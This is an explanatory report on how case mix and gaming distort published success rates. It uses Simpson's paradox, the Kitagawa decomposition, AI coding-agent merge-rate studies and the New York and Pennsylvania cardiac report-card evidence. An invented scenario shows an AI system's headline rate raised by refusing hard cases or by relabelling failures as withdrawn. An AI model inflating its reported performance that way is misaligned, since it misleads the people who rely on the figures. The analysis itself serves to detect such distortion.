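# Case-mix selection and gaming when AI systems are judged on public outcome metrics

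## How the mix of cases shapes a success rate

Case-mix selection means taking or refusing cases in a way that changes the difficulty of a caseload. Gaming means raising a measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. Both matter when people act on published success rates, as when a patient picks a surgeon or a company decides whether software should answer its customers. Medicine has the longest experience of the problem, because governments began publishing the death rates of hospitals and surgeons decades ago. The problem now also affects AI systems, because their makers publish success rates for diagnosis, driving, programming or customer service, often beside a figure for people doing the same work.

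Even when nobody cheats, comparing two success rates does not show who does the work better, because each rate is an average that depends on the mix of cases.

### What goes into the figure

The headline rate is the single success or failure figure published for a system, person or institution, and its denominator is the set of cases it counts. Changing the denominator changes the rate, sometimes by a lot. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or turn down) that five AI coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. GitHub Copilot's requests without a human co-author had a merge rate of 6.2%. More than half of them were labelled as unfinished drafts, and leaving those out raised the rate to 13.3% without any change to the code.

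Case mix is the make-up of the cases by difficulty or risk, and a stratum is a group of cases of similar difficulty or risk. Patients are not spread across hospitals at random. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide to research on joint replacement, explains that severe cases may well go to university hospitals, which then rank lower than they deserve. The effect on rankings can be large. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* examined deaths within 30 days of a hip fracture in the Netherlands. Nine hospitals had unusually high mortality in the raw figures. After correction for case mix, only three of those nine still did, along with five others.

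A formula makes the dependence exact. Let w_k be the share of cases that fall in stratum k, and r_k the success rate in that stratum. The headline rate R is then

R = Σ w_k × r_k

that is, the sum over all strata of share times success rate. Since the shares add up to one, R is a weighted average and must lie somewhere between the worst stratum rate and the best. There are two ways to raise it: do better within a stratum, or shift weight toward strata where the success rate is already high.

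### Behind on every kind of case, ahead overall

Take an invented example. An AI system and a group of people each handle 1,000 cases, some easy and some hard.

| | AI system: cases | AI system: successes | People: cases | People: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 855 (95%) | 300 | 291 (97%) |
| Hard | 100 | 60 (60%) | 700 | 490 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 915 (91.5%) | 1,000 | 781 (78.1%) |

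The AI system's overall success rate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%, and the people's is 0.3 × 97 + 0.7 × 70 = 78.1%. People do better on both easy and hard cases, but the AI system's overall rate is 13.4 percentage points higher because 90% of its cases are easy, compared with 30% of the people's.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox: an association that holds in every subgroup disappears or changes direction when the subgroups are combined. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described it around 1900, and it took its name from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) sets out when it can happen. Difficulty has to be correlated with who handles the case; if both sides had the same shares of easy and hard cases, no reversal would be possible. The success rates also have to overlap across difficulty levels, as they do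 here, where the AI system's rate on easy cases (95%) is well above the people's rate on hard ones (70%). With the people's caseload held fixed, the AI system moves ahead once about 52% of its own cases are easy.

The encyclopedia cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. This is only mildly reassuring, because real caseloads are not random. Somebody usually decides who gets which case. A comparison can also be badly wrong without being reversed.

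Still, real reversals are well documented. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) recounts that in Berkeley's graduate admissions data, women's overall admission rate was about 14 percentage points below men's, although women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments.

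In a recent study of pull requests from five AI coding agents, Yu and colleagues compared those that named a co-author, usually a human, with those that did not. Across all five agents, 53.8% of the co-authored requests were merged, against 79.8% of the others. But within four of the five agents, the co-authored requests were merged more often. The pooled result differed because OpenAI's Codex produced 65% of all the requests, had a high merge rate and almost never listed a co-author. A manager who saw only the pooled rates might well tell staff to let the agents work alone.

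### Splitting the gap

Once the stratum figures are available, anyone can work out how much of a gap comes from case mix. The usual method goes back to Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, who published it in 1955 to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formula. Keep w_k and r_k for the AI system's shares and success rates, and write v_k and s_k for the people's. Then

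case-mix part = Σ (w_k − v_k) × (r_k + s_k) / 2

performance part = Σ (r_k − s_k) × (w_k + v_k) / 2

The case-mix part is the difference in each case type's share multiplied by the average of the two success rates for that type, added up across types. For easy cases, the difference in shares is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 and the average success rate is 96%, which gives +57.6 points. For hard cases, the difference is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 and the average is 65%, which gives −39.0 points. The sum is +18.6 points.

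The performance part is the difference in success rates for each type of case, weighted by that type's average share. The AI system's success rate is 2 points lower on easy cases, which have an average share of 0.6, so they contribute −1.2 points. Its rate is 10 points lower on hard cases, which have an average share of 0.4, so they contribute −4.0 points. The total is −5.2 points.

Case mix contributes 18.6 points to the lead and performance subtracts 5.2, which leaves the 13.4-point total. Case mix therefore accounts for more than the whole lead.

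The averaging is a convention. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that either side's rates can serve as the reference instead, and the choice affects the answer. If people had handled the AI system's caseload, they would have succeeded in 94.3% of cases, 2.8 points more than it did. If the AI system had handled theirs, it would have succeeded in 70.5%, 7.6 points less than they did. Averaging the AI system's two shortfalls gives the figure of −5.2. People do better on all three measures in this example, but the size of the gap that matters depends on the firm's plans. A firm that means to keep its AI system on easy work should care about the 2.8-point gap, and one that means to hand over the entire job should care about the 7.6-point gap. Kitagawa herself warned that no single summary figure can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates, in a later paper quoted by Keiding and Clayton (2014)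 in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*.

### Which strata?

The label "performance part" is slightly misleading, because that part also includes whatever the strata fail to capture. If the AI system's hard cases were milder than the people's hard cases, the split would count that difference as good performance by the system.

Accounting for the mix of cases can reverse a result, as a Danish example from 1882 shows. The economist and statistician Harald Westergaard asked whether doctors lived shorter lives than other men. Keiding and Clayton reprint the figures. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the doctors under study died. National death rates for men of the same ages would have produced 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where people died younger. When Westergaard used separate death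 rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, he calculated 392 expected deaths, which made doctors look healthy. He advised subdividing the data until further division stopped changing the result. Hospital statisticians still divide actual by expected deaths, and call the result the observed-to-expected ratio.

Yu and colleagues did much the same with the coding agents, and the reversal they had found did not hold up. Copilot's co-authored requests were merged 41.2 percentage points more often than its other requests. Comparing requests only within the same code repository reduced the difference to 36.2 points, and adjusting for the number of commits (saved steps of work) in each request reduced it to 24.4. Among requests with more than one commit, the difference was 4.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. That comparison included only 38 requests without a co-author,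 so there could still be a moderate effect.

Dividing cases further is not always right, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates confounders, which influence both who handles a case and how it turns out, from mediators, which lie on the path from the handling to the outcome. An analyst should stratify by confounders but, when estimating a total effect, not by mediators. Commit count could be either. Copilot's co-authored requests had a median of four commits, and the others had one. If human help turns a one-commit draft into a finished change, holding the number of commits fixed removes part of the benefit being measured. An analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether commit count is a confounder or a mediator, because both causal stories can produce identical data. A workable rule for comparing AI systems with people is to define difficulty by what was known before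 anyone started on the case.

### Four ways to reach 95%

Suppose the AI system in the invented example publishes a success rate of 95.0% a year later, up from 91.5%. At least four things could explain the rise. The last column of the table counts successes among all 2,000 cases that arrived, including the 1,000 handled by people.

| What changed | AI system's headline rate | Successes among all 2,000 cases |
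|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 91.5% | 1,696 |
| Better work: success rises to 98% on easy cases and 68% on hard ones | 95.0% | 1,731 |
| Matching: the AI system swaps its 100 hard cases for 100 of the people's easy ones | 95.0% | 1,704 |
| Harmful selection: the AI system refuses its 100 hard cases and nobody else takes them | 95.0% | 1,636 |
| Gaming: staff relabel 37 of its 85 failures as "withdrawn" and drop them from the denominator | 95.0% | 1,696 |

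Better work is what readers of a headline rate normally assume.

Matching is a sensible form of selection that sends each case to whoever handles it best, allowing for what else they could be doing. The swap loses two successes on the easy cases and gains ten on the hard ones. It also lowers the people's headline success rate from 78.1% to 75.4%, although they work as well as before and total successes rise. A reader who saw only the two published rates would conclude that the AI system was extending its lead. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar matching among AI agents, since maintainers in its sample accepted 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes but only 45.6% of Devin's.

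With harmful selection, the AI system's success rate rises by the same amount, but 60 cases that would have succeeded now fail. This is the long-standing worry about surgical report cards, which publish each surgeon's death rate and so may give surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients. The rate would rise just as far if a company kept its system off hard cases out of honest caution. Whether the refusals do harm depends on where the refused cases go. If the people took on all 100 in addition to their own, total successes would reach 1,706 and the refusals would have done good.

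Gaming leaves every case exactly as it was. Only the record changes.

The 95.0% alone is not enough to tell these four apart. The last column distinguishes them, but filling it in requires counting every case that arrived, including those the AI system never handled.

### When case mix counts against the AI system

So far the AI system has had the easier caseload. It can also have the harder one, for instance when people handle routine work themselves and pass on only the cases they could not resolve. If the two caseloads in the example are swapped, the AI system's success rate is 70.5% and people's is 94.3%. The AI system is then 23.8 points behind overall, although it is never more than 10 points behind on any one kind of case.

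A changing mix of cases can also hide progress over time. Pinna and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of Devin's pull requests rose from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of new features in its work grew by 9.8 percentage points. Across all five agents, maintainers accepted 66.1% of feature pull requests and 82.1% of documentation ones, so the rise may understate how much Devin improved. The understatement is probably small, because even if all the extra feature work had displaced documentation, the shift would have lowered Devin's acceptance rate by less than two points.

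A larger distortion appeared in an experiment by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Starting in August 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI (uncertainty range: 15% less to 9% more). Random assignment gave the two groups the same case mix among the listed tasks, but between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks off the list because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. The unlisted tasks are presumably those where AI helps most, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the real speed-up.

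## Cardiac surgery report cards and the patients refused

Some developers in METR's experiment held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania could likewise turn away very sick patients in the early 1990s, when the two states began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. The operation uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery.

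### How the death rates became public

New York's health commissioner had noticed wide differences between hospitals in deaths and complications after heart surgery, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*. In 1989 the state set out to reduce bypass deaths. On 5 December 1990 the New York Times printed the number of operations and the risk-adjusted death rate for every hospital in the state that performed them. Risk adjustment corrects statistically for how ill each hospital's patients were.

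The state had not planned to name surgeons. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, sued for the data under the freedom of information law, won, and published the surgeons' figures in December 1991. From 1992 the health department released both sets of figures annually. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) describes the rules. The reports covered only surgeons who had done at least 200 bypasses in three years. A hospital or surgeon whose adjusted death rate was more than 150% above the state average faced a review, and the reviewing committee could ask them to stop operating for a time.

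In Pennsylvania a state agency, the Health Care Cost Containment Council, published figures for hospitals and surgeons together in November 1992. The agency works out an expected range for each provider and rates the actual result as lower than expected, as expected or higher, as Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues (2010) explain in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*

At least some hospitals responded as supporters of the reports had hoped. Zhang describes one in New York that reviewed its results and found that its best surgeon was fully booked with planned operations. Urgent cases, which were usually harder, went to two surgeons without good training in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired someone to take over planned operations, gave more of the hard cases to its best surgeon and told the other two to stop doing bypasses.

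### Following patients whom surgeons could not select

To weigh such gains against any harm from refusals, researchers have to follow both the patients surgeons operated on and those they turned away. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) did this in *Is More Information Better?*, using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The claims covered about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients and 968,000 elderly bypass patients from 1987 to 1994.

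The economists used heart attack patients because hospitals have little say over who has a heart attack. These patients arrive as emergencies and nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive. Most bypass surgery is elective, which leaves time to turn a patient down. Heart attack patients are also realistic candidates for the operation. Among elderly patients who had a heart attack in 1994, 16% had a bypass within a year. As a check, the economists tested whether the report cards had changed the number of heart attack admissions, and the estimated effect was minuscule.

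Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the reports began and subtracts the change in other states over the same years. This removes the effects of nationwide changes, such as better drugs, and of lasting differences between states. The method relies on the assumption that, without the reports, the two states would have followed the same trend as the others.

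Dranove and colleagues measured patients' prior illness by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission, so lower spending indicates a healthier group.

| Average hospital spending in the year before admission | New York and Pennsylvania, 1990 | New York and Pennsylvania, 1994 | Change | Change in all other states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% | +0.1% | −7.1 points |
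| Heart attack patients | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% | +9.4% | −0.9 points |

Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards and stayed about the same elsewhere.

The full analysis makes the same comparison by regression. For a patient's outcome Y, the core of the model is

Y = A + B + g × Z + p × L + error

where A is a constant for the patient's state, B is a constant for the year, and Z stands for age, sex, race and rural residence. L equals 1 if the patient's state had a report card in force that year and 0 otherwise, so p is the estimated effect of the report cards. The economists ran everything twice, once with New York's reports taking effect in 1991 and once in 1993, because the surgeons' figures came later than the hospitals'. Pennsylvania's start date was 1993 in both versions.

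In a similar model for whole hospitals, bypass patients' prior illness fell by an estimated 3.7 to 5.3%, depending on the start date and on whether illness was measured by spending or by days in hospital. There was no such fall among heart attack patients.

Report cards also led to more surgery. A heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on the start date used, from a base of 13.1%. All of the increase was among healthier patients, those with no hospital stay in the year before the heart attack. The next table adds up the published estimates for each group, with the 1991 start date first and the 1993 date second.

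| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.81 / +1.39 points | +0.16 / −0.13 points |
| Angioplasty | −1.73 / −0.96 points | −1.50 / −1.72 points |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.20 / −0.18 points | +2.07 / +2.12 points |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.15 / −0.11 points | +0.40 / +0.41 points |
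| Death | +0.37 / +0.13 points | +0.35 / +0.82 points |

Angioplasty, the main alternative to a bypass, opens the blocked artery from inside with a balloon on a thin tube. Doctors used it less on both groups, though only the decline among sicker patients was consistently statistically significant.

The worst result was for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues give the rise among sicker patients as about 2.3 points, on a base of 9.4%. That figure measures the change relative to healthier patients, whose rate fell slightly, so the rate among sicker patients rose by about 2.1 points.

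The evidence on deaths is much weaker and does not establish that report cards caused any. Across all heart attack patients, mortality within a year rose by 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33%, but the rise was only marginally significant, and only with one of the two start dates. For sicker patients, the rise of 0.82 percentage points was statistically significant, but the estimate with the earlier start date was not.

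### How firm the findings are

The shift toward healthier surgical patients persisted when the economists compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Bypass rates rose by 0.98 percentage points among healthier heart attack patients and fell by 0.96 points among sicker ones. The extra hospital spending they had found, about 4% per patient, was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

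The harm is less certain. The average rise in heart failure readmissions disappeared when the model gave New York and Pennsylvania their own time trend, although the gap between sicker and healthier patients stayed at 2.3 points. The fall in procedures can hardly explain the size of the effect by itself. In the main results, sicker patients had 1.3 to 1.9 fewer procedures per hundred people, yet about 2.1 more per hundred returned with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became slower and more cautious with sick patients generally. Treatment within a day of admission did become rarer, but much of their explanation depends on changes they could not observe.

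The matching of patients to hospitals also appeared to improve. Each hospital's heart attack patients became more alike in how ill they had been, and teaching hospitals took on sicker patients. Among bypass patients, prior spending on care held steady at teaching hospitals and fell by about 19% at other hospitals.

Wang and colleagues object that this analysis is based on matching inferred from a hospital's teaching status, not on the published ratings. In their own Pennsylvania data, from 1998 to 2005, surgeons with poor ratings lost both severely ill and milder cases. Zhang studied whether the sickest heart attack patients within New York's hospitals went to the best surgeons, and found no statewide change. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, where competition was strongest, this sorting improved after the hospital reports and then weakened once surgeons had individual scores. That pattern makes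 sense because a hospital with a single score gains by giving its hardest cases to its best surgeon, while a surgeon with a personal score may prefer to avoid them.

### Deaths after surgery and deaths among everyone at risk

Studies of the patients who had surgery, summarised in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), gave much more favourable results. Edward Hannan and colleagues followed three groups of New York providers from 1989 to 1992. Risk-adjusted mortality fell from 2.72% to 2.19% in the best group, from 4.24% to 2.51% in the middle group and from 7.12% to 2.77% in the worst. Chance probably accounts for some of that convergence, since hospitals that have an unusually bad year tend to be closer to average later. Statewide, risk-adjusted mortality fell by 41%.

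Hannan's study had no comparison group outside New York, but Eric Peterson and colleagues at Duke University compared the state with the whole country. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide. The Duke researchers also found no evidence that access to bypass surgery had declined, as California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reported at the time. Dranove and colleagues found that the total number of operations rose. Surgeons could still have chosen different patients without operating less.

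When Dranove and colleagues restricted their analysis to bypass patients, they also found an improvement, with mortality within a year of the operation falling by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. Report cards thus appear to save lives when only people who had surgery are counted, but to harm sicker patients when the analysis includes everyone who might have had it.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Of 1,000 candidates for surgery, 200 are very ill. Among the other 800, 2% die after the operation. Among the very ill, 12% die with surgery and 20% die without it.

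| | Deaths after surgery | Death rate after surgery | Deaths among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons operate on everyone | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% | 40 |
| Surgeons refuse 100 of the very ill | 28 of 900 | 3.1% | 48 |

The death rate after surgery falls by almost a quarter while eight more people die. No surgeon has become better or worse.

This example shows harm only because it assumes that surgery helps the very ill. If 12% of them died with or without an operation, refusing 100 would leave total deaths at 40, and the surgical death rate would still fall to 3.1%. If surgery made their chances worse, refusals would save lives. Evidence that surgeons turned sick patients away therefore doesn't show harm unless someone has also tracked what happened to those patients.

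New York's angioplasty patients died in hospital less often than Michigan's because they were healthier. Campanella and colleagues recount that from 1998 to 2000, 0.83% of angioplasty patients died in hospital in New York, against 1.54% in Michigan, which did not require public reporting. After Mauro Moscucci and colleagues adjusted for the patients' other illnesses, there was no significant difference.

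### What the doctors reported

Schneider and Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania's heart specialists for *Influence of cardiac-surgery performance reports on referral practices and access to care* (1996). Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Fifty-nine percent of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

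In a later survey of New York cardiologists who perform angioplasty, almost 80% agreed that the published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients, as Robeznieks (2005) reported in American Medical News. One response, quoted in HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, was that doctors decide every day against procedures that are too dangerous for the patient. This is partly persuasive, because a decision influenced by published death rates may still be a good one. It is less persuasive as a response to a survey in New York and Massachusetts that asked about motive. Almost two-thirds of those respondents said they had avoided an angioplasty at least twice because they worried about their published results, according to *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019).

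Doctors who dislike being ranked have some reason to exaggerate the damage, and none of these surveys checked their answers against records. But the records that Dranove and colleagues analysed showed the same shift without relying on doctors' own accounts.

### Angioplasty and patients in shock

The temptation to refuse patients is greater in angioplasty than in bypass surgery because the risk varies so much from patient to patient. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) gives death rates of about 0.6% after a planned angioplasty, close to 5% after one for a major heart attack, and more than 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. A cardiologist who does 200 planned procedures can expect one or two deaths. Treating five patients in shock as well adds two expected deaths and raises the unadjusted death rate from 0.6%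 to about 1.6%.

States with public reports perform angioplasty on a smaller share of heart attack patients. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which had public reports, with those in seven nearby states without them. In 2010, 37.7% of heart attack patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the other states. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the shares were 41.5% and 46.7%.

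Massachusetts started reporting later than New York, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. Before reporting began, its angioplasty rate was 40.6%, close to its neighbours' 41.8%. Afterwards, its rate was nearly unchanged at 41.1%, while theirs had risen to 45.6%.

The effect of the missing procedures on deaths is less clear. Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall heart attack mortality between the two groups of states. Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015) did find a difference among 84,121 heart attack patients of all insurance types, in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*. They report odds ratios, where 1 means equal odds and a higher number means greater odds in the reporting states.

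| Heart attack patients | Odds of dying in hospital, reporting states against others |
|---|---|
| Those who had an angioplasty | 0.71 |
| Those who did not | 1.30 |
| All | 1.21 |

Public reporting looks effective if only angioplasty patients are counted. But moving moderately sick patients out of the treated group could produce the first two rows by itself, without changing any patient's outcome. That alone could not produce the third row, so either some patients died because they weren't treated, or patients in the reporting states were sicker in ways that the adjustment missed.

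A study of shock patients gives some support to the second possibility. In *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*, Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019) found that reporting states used pumps and similar devices less often and had higher hospital mortality. But among patients whose shock came with a heart attack, mortality was the same in reporting and non-reporting states. If fear of the angioplasty reports were causing deaths, they should appear in this group.

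### Taking shock cases out of the reports

New York's health department tried to remove the incentive to turn away shock patients by excluding them from the published angioplasty results, on a trial basis in 2006 and permanently from 2008. If doctors had been avoiding these patients because of the reports, the share who were treated should then have risen faster in New York than elsewhere.

In an analysis that Zimmet describes, James McCabe and colleagues found that New York's shock patients were more likely to have an angioplasty after public reporting standards changed. The share who had one rose from 30.5% in 2002–2005 to 39.7% in 2006–2012, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment, New York's patients were 28% more likely to have the procedure than before, compared with a 9% increase in four other states. Deaths also fell significantly faster in New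 York, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016).

Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016) reached a different answer in the same year. In *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, they matched New York's shock patients with similar patients in Michigan.

| Share of shock patients who had an angioplasty | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
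|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by 9.6 points and Michigan's by 16.6, although Michigan had made no such policy change. On these figures, the exclusion did not help New York catch up. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave similar results. McCabe's team had used the same three states plus Massachusetts, so the choice of states does not obviously explain the disagreement. The two teams used different hospital databases, and only one matched patients individually. Both teams agree that New York treated fewer shock patients throughout.

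In 2010 the state also excluded from its report cards some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, with no visible effect. In *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017) found that arrest patients in New York were 21% less likely to have an angioplasty than those elsewhere before the change and 18% less likely after it, a difference well within chance.

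Excluding shock patients from the reports may do little if doctors cannot count on the exclusion. Singh and colleagues point out that a reviewer can later decide that a patient did not meet the definition of shock, which puts the death back on the doctor's record. New York's doctors also began to run a heart-pressure test on a larger share of shock patients, while its use in heart attack patients generally was falling. The test is one way to document that a patient qualifies for exclusion. Alternatively, New York's cardiologists may have been more conservative for reasons unrelated to the reports, in which case changing the reports would probably have little effect.

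### Whether publication improved care

Campanella and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of public reporting, mostly American and about heart care. Fourteen found benefits, nine found no significant effect, three had mixed results, and one, by Dranove and colleagues, found harm. In a pooled analysis of ten studies, public reporting was associated with a 15% lower risk of death (uncertainty range 8 to 21%).

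The average deserves little weight. The reviewers rated the evidence as low quality, and disagreement between the studies measured 99.1% on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six of the ten studies compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began, which the reviewers acknowledge can make general medical progress look like an effect of the reports. The studies also counted different groups of patients. At least four counted only patients who had a procedure, whose death rate can fall through refusals alone, while others counted everyone who came in with a given illness. The dispute is about the difference between these two measures, so averaging them cannot settle it.

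A review published in August 2026 adds little to the earlier evidence. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues conclude that reporting has modestly improved some outcomes and may also have led providers to avoid high-risk patients. They did not pool results or formally assess the studies for bias.

The best evidence that public reporting can work without leading doctors to refuse patients comes from London. Britain began publishing results for individual angioplasty operators in 2012, and Kelham and colleagues describe a study of more than 120,000 patients in London between 2005 and 2015. Deaths within 30 days had been rising, but fell by 35% after publication began. Patients were becoming older and sicker, and more of them arrived in shock, so easier cases probably don't explain the fall. However, the study had no comparison region, and it counted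 only treated patients, so it cannot show what happened to anyone the cardiologists declined. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service may feel less pressure from the figures than American doctors, whose patients may have more choice.

It is unclear whether patients use report cards to choose surgeons or hospitals, even in the United States. Jha and Epstein (2006) tested how well New York's report cards on bypass surgery predicted later results. They found that patients who picked a top-rated surgeon or hospital were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter, yet good results brought no later gain in market share. The surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. If those surgeons were worse, their departure helped every later patient, and a study that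 ends in 1994 would miss most of the benefit. Dranove and colleagues likewise note that their own study covers at most the first four years, which is too short a time for weak surgeons to leave or for hospitals to invest heavily in skill.

Some of the improvement may not require publishing the results. Ontario gave hospitals their bypass results in confidence from 1994 to 1998 and made them public later. Campanella and colleagues report that adjusted mortality fell by 29% between the years without reports and the confidential period, and that deaths in hospital fell faster than in the rest of Canada. Mortality did not fall further once the results were public. One province is weak evidence, and the early gains may have left less room for later ones. But if hospitals improve mainly because they see their own results, publishing those results adds little benefit and gives hospitals a reason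 to refuse the sickest patients.

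## How risk adjustment works and what it misses

New York adjusted its published death rates for how ill each surgeon's patients were. If the adjustment had been perfect, a surgeon of average skill would have had nothing to gain by refusing very sick patients. A patient with a 20% risk of dying would add 0.2 to the surgeon's expected deaths and, on average, 0.2 to the actual deaths. Surgeons' reason to fear these patients therefore depended on how accurate the adjustment was.

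### From risk factors to a ratio

Risk adjustment starts with choosing risk factors, which are facts about a case that affect its outcome and that staff could know before treatment. In *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention*, McAllister, Ludman and colleagues (2016) chose risk factors for Britain's national audit of angioplasty. They listed ten that doctors considered important and hospitals recorded well enough to use, and left out anything that happened during or after the procedure. The final model has nine, including age, diabetes, kidney disease, cardiogenic shock and the urgency of the procedure. The data covered about 336,000 procedures in England and Wales from 2007 to 2011, and 1.7% of the patients died within 30 days.

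The next step is a logistic model, which turns the risk factors into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × x1 + b2 × x2 + … + bm × xm

Here p is the probability of death, each x is a risk factor, and each b is a weight estimated from past outcomes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value even though p stays between 0 and 1.

McAllister and colleagues calculate the risk for a 75-year-old man with diabetes whose procedure belongs to the second of five urgency groups. The sum starts at −6.089. He is 10.2 years older than the average patient, which adds 0.071 × 10.2. Diabetes adds 0.524 and the urgency group adds 1.004. The model then subtracts 0.016 × 10.2, because age raises risk slightly less in people with diabetes. The total is −4.000, which converts to a risk of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.80%.

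A good risk model needs both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. The audit's current model scored 0.86 on procedures from 2012, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time. Calibration means that predicted risks are right on average, so about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged but halve every hospital's observed-to-expected ratio. The audit's previous model, built on patients from 2001 to 2003, had a milder form of this problem. It still ranked later patients reasonably well but consistently overestimated their risk.

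To get a hospital's expected deaths E, the analyst adds up the predicted probabilities for all its patients. With O actual deaths, the observed-to-expected ratio is

O / E = O / (p1 + p2 + … + pn)

Multiplying the ratio by the region's average death rate gives a risk-adjusted rate. The first Massachusetts report card on bypass surgery, described in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (Normand and Shahian, 2007), shows how much this adjustment can matter. The table gives three of the 13 hospitals, with ratios calculated from the published rates.

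| Hospital | Operations in 2002 | Deaths within 30 days | Death rate | Expected death rate | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 381 | 15 | 3.94% | 2.94% | 1.34 |
| No. 13 | 419 | 15 | 3.58% | 1.91% | 1.87 |
| No. 9 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0.87% | 0 |

Hospital 3 had the highest death rate in the state, but it also had the sickest patients. After adjustment, hospital 13 had the worst result.

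### Direct and indirect standardization

In the invented example, an AI system and a group of people each handle 1,000 cases. There are only two strata, easy and hard, so no regression is necessary. The benchmark is the pooled success rate in each stratum, 95.5% on easy cases (1,146 of 1,200) and 68.75% on hard ones (550 of 800). Because the outcome measured is success, a ratio above 1 is good.

As before, w_k and r_k are the AI system's share of cases and success rate in stratum k. Write q_k for the pooled success rate in that stratum and u_k for its share of all 2,000 cases. Then

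indirect standardization: ratio = Σ w_k × r_k / Σ w_k × q_k

direct standardization: rate = Σ u_k × r_k

Indirect standardization estimates how an average performer would have done on the AI system's own caseload. Direct standardization applies the AI system's success rates for easy and hard cases to a common caseload, here 60% easy and 40% hard.

| | AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | 91.5% | 78.1% |
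| Observed successes | 915 | 781 |
| Expected successes at pooled rates | 928.25 | 767.75 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.986 | 1.017 |
| Indirectly standardized rate (ratio × 84.8%, the overall success rate) | 83.6% | 86.3% |
| Directly standardized rate | 81.0% | 86.2% |

Both methods correctly put people ahead, but the gap is only 2.7 points with the indirect method and 5.2 with the direct one. The indirect gap is smaller partly because the AI system's caseload consists mostly of easy cases, where it is only two points behind. It is also smaller because the system handled 900 of the 1,200 easy cases, so its own results largely determined its benchmark. If the benchmark used only the people's success rates, the system's ratio would be 915/943, or 0.970.

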